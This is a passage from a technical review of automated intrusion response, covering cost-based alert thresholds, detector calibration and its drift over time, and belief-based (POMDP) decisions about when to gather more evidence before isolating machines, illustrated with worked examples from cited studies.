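In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2002), Lee, Fan and colleagues built a simpler form of this rule into an automatic responder. They gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost on a relative scale, and the responder acted only if the damage cost was at least as large as the response cost. Guessing a password had a damage cost of 50 and a response cost of 20. Probing a network for weaknesses had a damage cost of 2 and a response cost of 5 to 7, so the responder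 only logged it.

The responder was tested on data from a simulated military network. Never responding would have cost 38,256 units. Responding to every detected attack cost 27,105 to 28,255 units, depending on the detection model. Responding only when an attack would cost more to ignore than to answer reduced this to between 24,646 and 25,776 units, and the same rule with perfect detection would have cost 24,046. The rule's whole saving came from ignoring probes, the only attacks that cost more to answer than to ignore.

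Lee and colleagues' responder treated every detection as certain. If a response costs R whether or not the attack is real, and prevents all the damage D, then C_FP is R, C_FN is D − R, and the threshold is R / D. For a guessed password, the threshold is 0.40. Lee and colleagues also proposed a penalty for cutting off a legitimate user, which could be 30 units for this attack. The penalty applies only when the case is harmless, so it raises C_FP to 50 and the threshold to 0.63. They included the penalty when they scored the results, but the responder did not use it to decide whether to act.

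The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, although an agent can often investigate first. It also evaluates each alert separately, so it understates the harm when the same error isolates thousands of laptops at once.

### Choosing the detector's setting and the response together

Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off.

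Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, extended a method they had published in 2001 for choosing the point on this curve with the lowest expected cost. With b for the base rate, f for the false-positive rate, d for the detection rate and C for the ratio C_FN / C_FP, the expected cost per event is

(1 − b) × f + b × (1 − d) × C

in units of one false alarm. Their example is a detector similar to one that Columbia University entered in a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency. The simulated network there had 660,000 sessions a day, of which 43 were intrusion attempts. They assumed that failing to respond to an attack costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The table applies their formula to a whole day, and adds a cost ratio of 5 for comparison.

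| False positives per 100,000 harmless sessions | Attacks detected | False alarms a day | Attacks missed a day | Daily cost at a ratio of 500 | Daily cost at a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 13 | 17.2 | 8,613 | 99 |
| 5 | 66% | 33 | 14.6 | 7,343 | 106 |
| 7 | 68% | 46 | 13.8 | 6,926 | 115 |
| 10 | 70% | 66 | 12.9 | 6,516 | 131 |
| 15 | 72% | 99 | 12.0 | 6,119 | 159 |

If a missed attack does 500 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector's most sensitive setting does the least harm overall. The strictest setting is best if the ratio is only 5, as it might be when the response is disruptive. A team that uses one detector to trigger both mild and drastic actions therefore needs more than one cut-off.

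Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, drew the same choice as geometry. Points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line across the ROC plot, with slope

((1 − b) / b) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The slope is the number of points by which detection must rise to justify one more point of false-positive rate. In the DARPA example with a ratio of 500, it is about 31. The last step in the table adds 2 points of detection for 0.005 points of false positives, or 400 to one, so it is well worth taking. The slope is steeper when attacks are rarer or false alarms do more harm. If it is steep enough, the setting with the lowest expected loss never raises an alert, and the organisation should not use the detector for that response.

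Ulvila and Gaffney found that adding a second, identical detector with independent errors cut the expected cost to less than a third, provided that the defender responded when either raised an alert. If intrusions were rarer than about 2.5 per million sessions, responding only when both did had a lower expected cost. Raising the cost of a false alarm has the same effect as making attacks rarer, so an agent could reasonably copy memory after one alert but isolate a server only after two. The reduction is smaller if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks.

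The table also shows why precision alone is a poor guide to whether a single alert is real. At the most sensitive setting, the detector raises about 31 true alerts and 99 false ones a day, a precision of 24%. But raising detection from 70% to 72% added 33 false alerts a day and fewer than one true one, so only about 2.5% of the extra alerts are real. An agent needs a probability for each score, because if it assigned 24% to every alert, it would isolate laptops on borderline alerts that justify no more than copying memory.

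### Turning scores into probabilities

A detector's score is not necessarily a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Canale checked this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where an attack counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A perfect score is 0, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25. The fusion method that discounts common signals ranked alerts well but scored 0.24. Fusion across linked people and machines, with tuned rules as input, scored 0.10. The confidences stated by two commercial language models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

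Calibration methods correct such scores using past alerts whose true cause is known. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the most common ones. Platt scaling converts a score s to

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

and chooses the numbers A and B that best fit the known cases. It has only two numbers to estimate, so it can work with little data, but it assumes that the probability follows an S-shaped curve. Beta calibration, an extension with three numbers, allows more shapes.

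Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of a real attack. Suppose four equally large groups of alerts, ordered by score, contain 2%, 10%, 6% and 40% real attacks. The third group's rate is lower than the second's, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both 8%. It can fit any rising pattern, but its probabilities may be unreliable where there are few alerts.

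Neither method guarantees anything about future alerts unless they resemble the ones used for calibration. The base rate is the most obvious difference, since researchers often calibrate on data with many attacks. If the scores of attacks and of harmless events keep their old distributions, a simple correction works on the odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

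Suppose half of the calibration data were attacks and a new event gets a 90% probability of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. At Axelsson's site, where 2 records in 100,000 are malicious, the corrected probability is about 0.02%.

Average calibration can improve while the largest errors grow. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) sorted predictions into groups and measured the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in each group. Platt scaling cut the average gap from 0.157 to 0.039, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. But the largest gap rose from 0.36 to 0.46 with Platt scaling and to 0.48 with isotonic regression. For automated containment, the groups around each action's threshold matter most, and a low average gap is only weak evidence that the probabilities there are accurate.

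The choice of method also depends on the detector. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites an older comparison in which Platt scaling with a small calibration set could introduce errors for random forests, which combine many decision trees. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) used isotonic regression on random forests. With a cut-off of 0.30 for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page, the detection rate rose from 40% to 64%.

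The cost rule makes 0.30 the right cut-off if missing such an attack is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The false-positive rate stayed below 1%, which may still be too high where attacks are rare.

### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

Security companies retrain their detectors often, and each new version may give the same file a different score. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a paper from Cisco, proposes attaching a fixed false-positive rate to each score. A calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a rate of 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. A customer can then block at one score and alert at a lower one, and keep both settings when the model changes.

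The method needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful. It sorts their scores and finds the cut-off that the desired share of them exceeds. To estimate a false-positive rate f to within a relative error r, it needs about

n = 4 / (r² × f)

harmless samples. That is 64,000 for a rate of 0.1% give or take a quarter, and 1.6 million for a rate of 0.001% give or take a half. Berlin tested it on 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. On transactions held back from calibration, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target at rates from 10% down to 0.1%. At 0.01%, the result rested on only 13 false alarms.

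An agent can't work out how likely an attack is from the false-positive rate alone. On the card data, the detector caught 83% of the fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of about 59%. At Axelsson's site, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of at most 2%. To apply the cost rule, a customer also has to supply the base rate and the detection rate.

Conformal prediction also uses known examples to set a cut-off, but comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form for detecting anomalies, the method compares a new event's score with the scores of n harmless examples and calculates

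(1 + number of examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The test compares a new event's score with the scores of harmless examples. It raises an alert if the share of all events, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 examples and a chosen rate of 0.1%, an event must score higher than all 999 to raise an alert. If the new event is harmless and comes from the same source as the examples, each of the 1,000 events is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any detector, even a useless one, because the guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate.

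Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the events carries no information. One form of it gives each event a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. A set containing both "harmless" and "attack" is a useful sign of doubt, and the agent can then pass the case to a person. However, the 95% is an average over all events, so if attacks are rare enough, a detector can meet it by always answering "harmless" and missing every attack. Calibrating separately on attacks avoids this but requires enough examples of them.

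Attackers can deliberately break exchangeability. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) altered attacker-controlled features of network traffic and found that a threshold set on clean traffic lost its guarantee. Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new traffic did not restore the guarantee, and the weighting became unstable when the traffic changed a lot.

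Removing the features that an attacker controls, along with every feature computed from them, prevented all the tested alterations from changing the detector's output on a benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices. It also lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. These results cover only that benchmark.

Ordinary changes in the data can also break the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied business data from the COVID-19 pandemic. An adaptive method that keeps adjusting its threshold restored the promised coverage, but its label sets became much less informative. Standard tests detected a change in every task, but could not distinguish the tasks where the guarantee failed badly from those where it held. An adaptive method also needs the true label soon after each prediction, and a security team may not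 discover a missed attack for weeks.

### How calibration decays

A detector can keep ranking events almost perfectly while its cut-off drifts. Canale showed this on BODMAS, a public collection of dated malware and harmless Windows programs. The model trained on three months of data, with a cut-off meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over the next eleven months, the ranking score never fell below 0.9986 out of 1.

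| Month | Ranking score | Actual false-positive rate, original model | Actual rate with monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.9993 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 0.9986 | 0.62% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 0.9998 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 0.9995 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 0.9997 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

This can happen because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless programs all score slightly higher than before but still lower than most malware, the order barely changes, but more harmless programs pass the cut-off.

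Suppose one new program in 1,000 is malicious. About half of the alerts would be real at the intended false-positive rate, but only 14% would be real at February's rate. An agent that still assumed 50% would go ahead with any action whose threshold was below 50%, even though the evidence would justify only those with thresholds below 14%.

Monthly retraining solved the problem in February but hardly helped in January. Retraining did help with new malware. By July, families that the original model had never seen made up 18% of the month's malware, and the retrained model caught 99.5% of all malware, against 96.2% for the original. Canale recommends monitoring both how many alerts a cut-off produces and how well the detector ranks programs. Because malicious programs are rare, a sudden rise in alerts usually means more false positives, and a team can spot the rise before labelling any alerts.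 A surge of real attacks would look similar at first, so someone still has to check a sample of the alerts.

Cut-offs also do not carry over reliably from one organisation to another. Canale set cut-offs on three simulated companies to allow ten false positives a day, then applied them to seven others. Average daily false positives ranged from 8.7 to 11, but each of the tuned or rarity-weighted fusion methods exceeded ten at two to four of the seven companies.

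### When the costs are uncertain

An obvious objection to basing the decision on costs is that organisations rarely know them in advance. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the costs change over time. Lee and colleagues warn that putting a figure on every factor is usually misleading, and they prefer relative scales. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest working through the steps of a response to find the cost of a false alarm, including staff time and disruption to users. For the cost of a missed attack, they suggest combining industry surveys with an analysis of the organisation's own systems.

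Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody states it. When Canale trained a language model to triage alerts, the model received 1 point for closing a false positive and 0 for sending it to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and gained half a point for sending it to review. Closing an alert gave the higher expected score whenever the probability of attack was below 0.4. Few security teams would openly choose this scoring, which in effect made a wrongful closure only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review.

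An error in the estimated costs matters more when the decision was close. The next table shows the thresholds from the worked example, recalculated with the ratio C_FP / C_FN ten times lower and ten times higher than estimated.

| Action | Threshold if the ratio is ten times lower | Threshold as estimated | Threshold if the ratio is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a machine's memory | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
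| Isolate a laptop | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Isolate a payment server | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

If 66% of alerts are real, copying memory and isolating the laptop are right across the whole range. If 2% are real, isolating the payment server is wrong across the whole range. The other three of the six decisions change, each in one direction only. A factor of ten more than covers some disputes about cost. For example, counting the banks' losses from the Target theft as well as Target's own raises C_FN about fourfold.

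The best detector setting can depend even less on the cost ratio. In the DARPA example, responding to alerts at the most sensitive of the five settings has the lowest cost for any ratio between about 38 and 55,000, so an estimate of 500 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing the choice.

Costs are also no more troublesome than the other inputs. In terms of odds, the rule is to act when

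(b / (1 − b)) × (d / f) × (C_FN / C_FP) > 1

A tenfold error in the false-positive rate changes the result exactly as much as a tenfold error in the cost ratio, and a tenfold error in a small base rate has almost the same effect. The share of real alerts in Uetz and colleagues' datasets ranged from 1% to 98%, a nearly 5,000-fold difference in odds. Many organisations may improve their decisions more by measuring precision than by refining their cost estimates.

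An organisation can also use ranges for these costs. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs between 5 and 20 units, and failing to isolate an infected one costs between 50 and 400. The threshold is then between 5 / 405, or about 0.01, and 20 / 70, or about 0.29. If the true costs fall within those ranges, an agent can isolate the laptop when the probability of infection is above 0.29 and leave it connected when the probability is below 0.01. Between those values, the decision depends on costs that nobody has settled, so there is good reason to involve a person.

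If the agent must decide alone, it can minimise its largest possible regret, which is the most it could lose compared with what it would have chosen if it had known the costs. The largest regret is (1 − p) × 20 − p × 50 for acting and p × 400 − (1 − p) × 5 for not acting. The two are equal at p = 25 / 475, or about 0.05, which is the ordinary threshold with each cost set to the midpoint of its range. The upper limits account for most of each midpoint, so whoever estimates the worst plausible breach largely determines how readily the agent acts.

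None of these rules allows for an attacker who changes the error rates. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore assume an intruder who can evade the detector in a share v of attacks, provoke false alarms in a share u of harmless events, and vary how often attacks occur, all within set limits. The detection rate falls from d to d × (1 − v), and the false-positive rate rises from f to u + f × (1 − u). They choose the detector and setting whose highest expected cost within those limits is lowest.

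The limits are hard to estimate, but even modest ones can sharply reduce a detector's precision. If an attacker could evade the DARPA example's detector in a fifth of attacks and provoke an alert in one harmless session in 1,000, the detector's precision at its most sensitive setting would fall from 24% to 3%. On average, its alerts would still justify copying a machine's memory, but not isolating a laptop.

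## When to wait for more evidence

An agent that is unsure about an alert can gather more evidence before deciding, for example by querying another log, scanning a disk or watching the machine for a few more minutes. This may prevent a needless outage, but it also gives a real intruder more time. The previous section's cost rule does not include this trade-off.

### A model of an attack the agent cannot see

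Researchers usually describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the system is in some state that the agent can't see directly, such as "no intrusion" or "intrusion under way". The agent chooses an action and receives a penalty that depends on the action and the true state. The state may then change, and the agent receives an observation, such as an alert or silence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

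*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) applies this model to operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost

J = C_1 + γ × C_2 + γ² × C_3 + ...

where C_t is the cost at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs.

The record of past observations grows at every step, but the agent doesn't have to keep it. If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the record that matters for the decision. Let T(s' | s, a) be the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s', and let Z(o | s', a) be the probability of then observing o. The update is

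new belief(s') = K × Z(o | s', a) × sum over all s of T(s' | s, a) × old belief(s)

where K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts the current state before the agent looks. Z then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely.

### What alerts and silence do to the belief

Suppose there are only two states, attack and no attack, and assume for now that the state doesn't change. The belief in an attack starts at 0.001. In each interval, the detector raises an alert with probability d = 0.9 if there is an attack and f = 0.01 if there is none. The belief is easiest to update as odds. An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by d / f, which is 90. An interval without an alert multiplies them by (1 − d) / (1 − f), which is about 0.1.

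| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One alert | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Two independent alerts in a row | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| One alert, then one silent interval | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| One alert, then two silent intervals | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Two independent alerts with two silent intervals between them | 0.083 | 0.08 |

One alert from this fairly good detector still leaves an attack unlikely, and two silent intervals cancel it out. Silence is this informative only because the detector catches most attacks. If it caught 10%, a silent interval would multiply the odds of an attack by 0.91, barely changing them. Silence is also weaker evidence when the sensor may be switched off. If there is a 5% chance that the sensor has not been reporting at all, no period of silence can reduce the odds by more than a factor of 20.

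An attack can also begin while the agent is watching. If the chance of this is 0.001 per interval, the prediction step adds about 0.001 to the belief each time, so even after many intervals without an alert, the belief levels off near 0.0001 instead of falling to zero.

### When the second alert repeats the first

The jump from 0.08 to 0.89 requires independent alerts. Independence here means that, once the true state is fixed, an alert from one detector does not change the chance of an alert from the other. In general, a second alert multiplies the odds by

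P(second alert | first alert, attack) / P(second alert | first alert, no attack)

If the second detector always repeats the first, both probabilities are 1 and the belief stays at 0.08. This happens when two products use the same signature, or when one rule fires on every packet of the same scan. An agent that mistook the repeat for independent evidence would raise its belief from 0.08 to 0.89, which is above the 0.80 threshold for isolating the payment server described in the previous section.

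Real detectors often fall between these extremes. Suppose the second detector repeats the first detector's result in a certain share of cases and produces an independent result in the rest.

| Share of cases in which the second detector copies the first | Second alert multiplies the odds by | Belief after both alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 45 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.14 |
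| 100% | 1 | 0.08 |

If the second detector copies the first in only one case in ten, the belief that the event is an attack falls by half. An independent detector would raise a false alert on the same harmless event just 1% of the time, so even occasional copying soon becomes the more likely explanation for a second false alert. By the same calculation, a small amount of dependence reduces the value of alerts most when the detector is good.

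*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) points out that a model with several detectors needs probabilities for the correlations between them, and that these probabilities may depend on the agent's actions, such as isolating a machine. The paper also treats a disk scan as part of a defensive action, after which the next observation has lower error rates.

### The price of another look

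Another look is worth paying for only if some result would change what the agent does. Let p be the belief in an attack, and let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of the two mistakes, as in the previous section. Without more evidence, the better choice has an expected cost of

L = the smaller of (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN

Now suppose the agent runs one more independent check, then acts if the check raises an alert and leaves the system alone if it doesn't. The check costs q. If the attack is real, the intruder also does D units of damage during the check that immediate action would have prevented. The expected cost is then

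q + (1 − p) × f × C_FP + p × (1 − d) × C_FN + p × d × D

The check is worthwhile if this is less than L. The delay counts only for attacks that the check detects, because C_FN already includes all the damage from the attacks it misses.

The next table applies the formula to the laptop and payment server from the previous section. The check has the same error rates as the detector above and costs 1 unit.

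| Decision | Belief | Better choice without a check | Its expected cost | Expected cost with an instant check | Check first if the delay does less damage than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, after one alert | 0.08 | Leave connected | 8.3 | 1.9 | 85 of 100 units |
| Laptop, after two alerts | 0.89 | Isolate | 1.1 | 2.1 | Never worthwhile |
| Payment server, after two alerts | 0.89 | Isolate | 110 | 24 | 107 of 250 units |

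After two alerts, a silent check would lower the belief to 0.45, still far above the laptop's threshold of 0.09, so the agent would isolate the laptop whatever the result. The formula does not apply to the laptop because it assumes that the agent holds back after a silent check. Checking would only add 1 unit of loss to the average loss of 1.1 units from isolating. But 0.45 is below the payment server's threshold, so a check could prevent a harmful mistake on the server. The same two alerts can therefore justify isolating a laptop immediately but checking again before isolating a server.

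The damage from a delay can grow faster than the delay. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) models an attacker who can try to take over another server at every step while the defender waits. The damage per step is the number of compromised servers raised to a power of at least 1. If the power is 2, an intruder with four servers does 16 times as much damage per step as an intruder with one. Waiting for another check may therefore do little harm in the first minutes of an attack but far too much an hour later.

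In the single-server version of this model, the defender's expected loss was highest when the defender put the probability of an intrusion at about 0.35. It was lower when the defender was certain of an intrusion, probably because a defender who is certain can respond at once, while one in doubt risks either responding to a false alarm or letting a real intrusion continue.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, give a simple condition for a case with two equally likely states. One observation is worth its cost c if

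(accuracy − 0.5) × (reward for a right decision − reward for a wrong one) > c

Tiger is a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Listening once raises the chance of choosing the safe door from 50% to 85%, which improves the average result of opening a door by 0.35 × 110, or 38.5 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. Opening a door would still lose 6.5 points on average, so the better agents tested on the puzzle listened about four times first.

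An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can undervalue evidence that becomes useful later. Cooper and Velasquez therefore give the agent a bonus for reducing its uncertainty. On a diagnosis task with several tests to choose from, this raised the share of correct decisions from 89.6% to 97.4%, but also raised the average number of tests from 5.8 to 9.7. Each test had a fixed price, and the illness did not get worse during testing. About four extra tests would be much harder to justify against an intruder who spreads during each one.

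### Why the best policy is often a threshold

An agent that keeps watching faces the same choice again at every step. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. "Stopping" means taking the defensive action, and "continuing" means waiting for the next observation. If V(p) is the best expected reward from belief p onwards, then, with no discounting of later rewards,

V(p) = the larger of (reward for stopping) and (reward for this step of waiting + expected V at the next belief)

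When only one defensive action is available, the best policy is often to stop waiting and take it once the believed probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. Plotted against that probability, the expected reward for stopping is a straight line. The value of waiting is a convex curve, because more information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average. Between any two of its points, a convex curve never rises above the straight line joining them, so the line for stopping can lie above the curve only over one unbroken range of probabilities. If stopping is best when an intrusion is certain, that range extends up to 1, and its lower end is the threshold.

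In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) proved this for a defender whose only action is to block a network's gateway, which stops any intrusion but also cuts off every customer. They built a working copy of a network with 31 components and counted alerts and login attempts in 30-second steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy in a simulation based on those measurements, where an intrusion had a 20% chance of starting at each step.

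A rule that blocked the gateway at the first alert acted before any intrusion had begun in 80% of the trials. A rule that always blocked it at step six acted too early in 50%. The trained policy performed close to a defender who knew the exact time of the intrusion. It learned to block the gateway, with high probability, once the total number of alerts passed about 130, without calculating a belief. The policy also received the elapsed time, which matters because harmless alerts will eventually reach any fixed total.

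Later that year, Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, let the defender take several actions in a fixed order: revoking user certificates, then blocking addresses the detector had flagged, and finally blocking the gateway. They proved that an optimal policy has a separate threshold for each action, and that each threshold is at least as high as the one before. The proof for several actions assumes that higher alert counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. Their measurements suggested that this assumption was reasonable.

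Their reward figures also show that the best threshold can be far from the one a one-step comparison gives. With a single stop, the immediate gain from stopping instead of waiting is 22.5 × p − 1, so an agent that looked only at the current step would stop whenever its belief p was above 0.04. But stopping also gives up one unit of reward for every later step of normal service, and intrusions begin after about 100 steps on average. Hammar and Stadler searched for the best setting for a rival method with one fixed threshold and chose 0.75.

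Separate policies trained against three scripted attackers prevented nearly all intrusions and seldom acted before one began. They did better than acting on every alert, and better than Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, when it was set to block traffic by its own rules. The results were weaker against the two more skilled attackers, whose activity produced alert counts much like those of normal traffic. Each evaluation included 500 simulated trials but only five on the working copy of the network. The attackers followed the same fixed scripts in training and testing, so the results show that the method can find a good threshold for a known attacker, but not how well that threshold holds against someone who adapts.

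### Waiting a set time after an alert

A security team can decide how long to wait for more evidence without tracking a belief about whether an attack is under way. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, studied policies that specify how long to wait before acting on an alert about a user. They derived the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each choice from the choices that may follow it.

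The best policy was hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a version that does not plan as far ahead. In simulation, this version behaved much like the best policy and did better than two common rules: a Bayes rule, which acts on the current probability of an attack, and an m-strikes rule, which acts after a set number of alerts.

The table of alerts and silence above suggests why counting strikes works poorly. Two alerts in a row raise the belief to 0.89, but the same alerts with two silent intervals between them leave it at 0.08. A two-strikes rule would act in both cases. A Bayes rule avoids this mistake if it counts the silent intervals as evidence, but it can still act too soon if it doesn't account for the value of the evidence about to arrive.

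### When the error rates are wrong

All of these methods depend on knowing how often the detector is wrong and whether its errors are linked. Suppose the agent assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, but the real rate is 5%. After two alerts, the agent's belief is 0.89, but the true probability is 0.24. The agent overstates the odds fivefold after one alert and 25-fold after two. Gathering more evidence with the wrong error rates can therefore make an agent more overconfident.

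*Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a system that tracks beliefs for a language-model agent, acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold if the model is outright wrong. If the error rates are merely uncertain, the paper suggests treating them as part of the hidden state. For example, the false-positive rate might be either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. The chance of two false alerts in a row is then the average of 0.01² and 0.05², or 0.0013, and two alerts raise the belief to only 0.38. The first alert makes the higher false-positive rate more likely, which weakens the second alert as evidence. Uncertainty about the error rates therefore has much the same effect as dependence between alerts.

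Cooper and Velasquez measured what happens when an agent misjudges its sensor's accuracy. In the Tiger problem, the sensor's accuracy stayed at 85% while the agent assumed a different figure. They ran 2,500 trials for each setting.

| Accuracy the agent assumed | Trials in which it chose the safe door | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.4% | 5.11 |
| 85% (correct) | 99.6% | 5.32 |
| 90% | 96.7% | 3.66 |
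| 95% | 97.2% | 4.30 |

Assuming that reports were 95% accurate raised the agents' rate of fatal choices sevenfold, from 0.4% to 2.8%, although Cooper and Velasquez describe the agents as robust. The rate rose because an agent that assumes 95% accuracy calculates 99.7% certainty from two matching reports and opens a door, when the true accuracy supports only 97.0%.

In this test, underestimating accuracy did less harm because the agent only listened for longer. But on the diagnosis task, a large error in either direction lowered the success rate from 97% to about 89%. Underestimating a detector's accuracy is therefore not always safe, and during a real intrusion the extra checks would also take time.

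In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked how much worse a sensor can get before a fixed policy loses a given share of its value. They measured this as the largest change allowed in any of the sensor's probabilities, and the answer varied enormously between three standard test problems.

| Test problem | Change that costs 5% of the value | Change that costs 25% |
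|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Baby, in which a carer must guess whether a baby is hungry | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks | 0.14 | 0.71 |

In Tiger, a fall in sensor accuracy from 85% to 83.5% is enough to reduce the value by a quarter, whereas in RockSample even a useless sensor reduces it by no more than 35%. Tiger is more sensitive because the penalty for opening a wrong door is ten times the reward for opening a right one, and a less accurate sensor leads to more wrong doors. Automated containment of a critical server is closer to Tiger than to RockSample, since the harm from one wrong response can outweigh the benefit of many right ones.

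A change in probability of 0.015 may also sound less important than it is. If it raised the false-positive rate in the earlier example from 1% to 2.5%, the true probability of an attack after two alerts would be 0.56 instead of 0.89.

One of the case studies by Kraske and colleagues compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts. One relies on a machine that is right 99% of the time, and the other combines several readings from a machine that is right about 90% of the time. Both let through about one faulty part in 100 when the machines work as expected, but the policy for the weaker machine tolerated a much larger drop in its accuracy. This favours requiring several moderately reliable signals over trusting one that is supposed to be nearly perfect, provided there is time to collect them.

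Kraske and colleagues also considered sensors whose errors depend on earlier readings, as they can when alerts are correlated. In a small rover example, this dependence lowered the tolerable change for a 10% loss only from 0.108 to 0.101. But the limit still applied to every reading, so the result does not cover a detector that copies another.

A policy can also be based on a wrong assumption about the attacker. Hammar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Many organisations treated it as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but the attackers had built it to destroy data. The mistake delayed effective responses. Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot correct an error like this if the agent has given the true explanation a probability of zero, because each update multiplies that probability by a number based on the evidence, and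 the result is still zero.

Their method lets the defender revise its model and plan as evidence arrives. They proved that the model settles on the best-fitting explanation among those the defender considers, though that explanation may still be wrong. On a test network of 64 servers with ten types of attack, the method blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort did and a smaller share of customers' traffic.

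### Why large networks need approximations

Even with a perfect model, finding the best policy soon becomes impractical. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) gives an upper limit of (number of actions × number of possible observations)^t on the number of different beliefs an agent could reach in t steps. With two actions and ten possible observations, the limit is about 10 trillion after ten steps.

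Hammar and Stadler's model had only three states, yet a leading method based on dynamic programming did not find a solution in the time allowed. Reinforcement learning came close to the best policy within an hour.

The number of states grows just as quickly. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) models a widely used simulated network in which each machine has five possible stages of intrusion and a service that is either available or not. That makes ten states per machine, so 20 machines would have 10^20 combinations, without counting the decoys that the defender can set up. The method searches ahead from the current belief about the network's state, and uses knowledge of which parts of the system affect which others to skip actions that cannot be best. It took less than 15 seconds to produce defences as effective as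 those other methods needed hours of training to learn.

Such methods usually approximate the belief as well. A particle filter keeps a collection of guesses about the true state, simulates the effect of the latest action on each, and favours the guesses that best explain the new observation. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025), the agent picks one of these guesses at random and passes it to a trained policy. This keeps the policy's input small but leaves out how sure the agent is. If the belief that a machine is infected is 0.08, about one guess in twelve would show an infection, and a policy given that guess would have no information about the other eleven.

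*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) instead uses a separate probability that each component is safe. For 64 machines that are each either safe or infected, this takes 64 numbers instead of one for each of the 18 quintillion possible combinations. But separate probabilities can't record that two machines are likely to be infected together. When DigiCert found malware on one support computer, for example, an agent using separate probabilities would not automatically have raised its estimate that the other was infected.

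## Training policies that withstand wrong observations

In large computer networks, the reinforcement-learning policies that replace exact planning are usually neural networks that take an observation and output a probability for each action. Training adjusts the neural network so that actions followed by higher total rewards become more likely. Developers then normally deploy it without further training.

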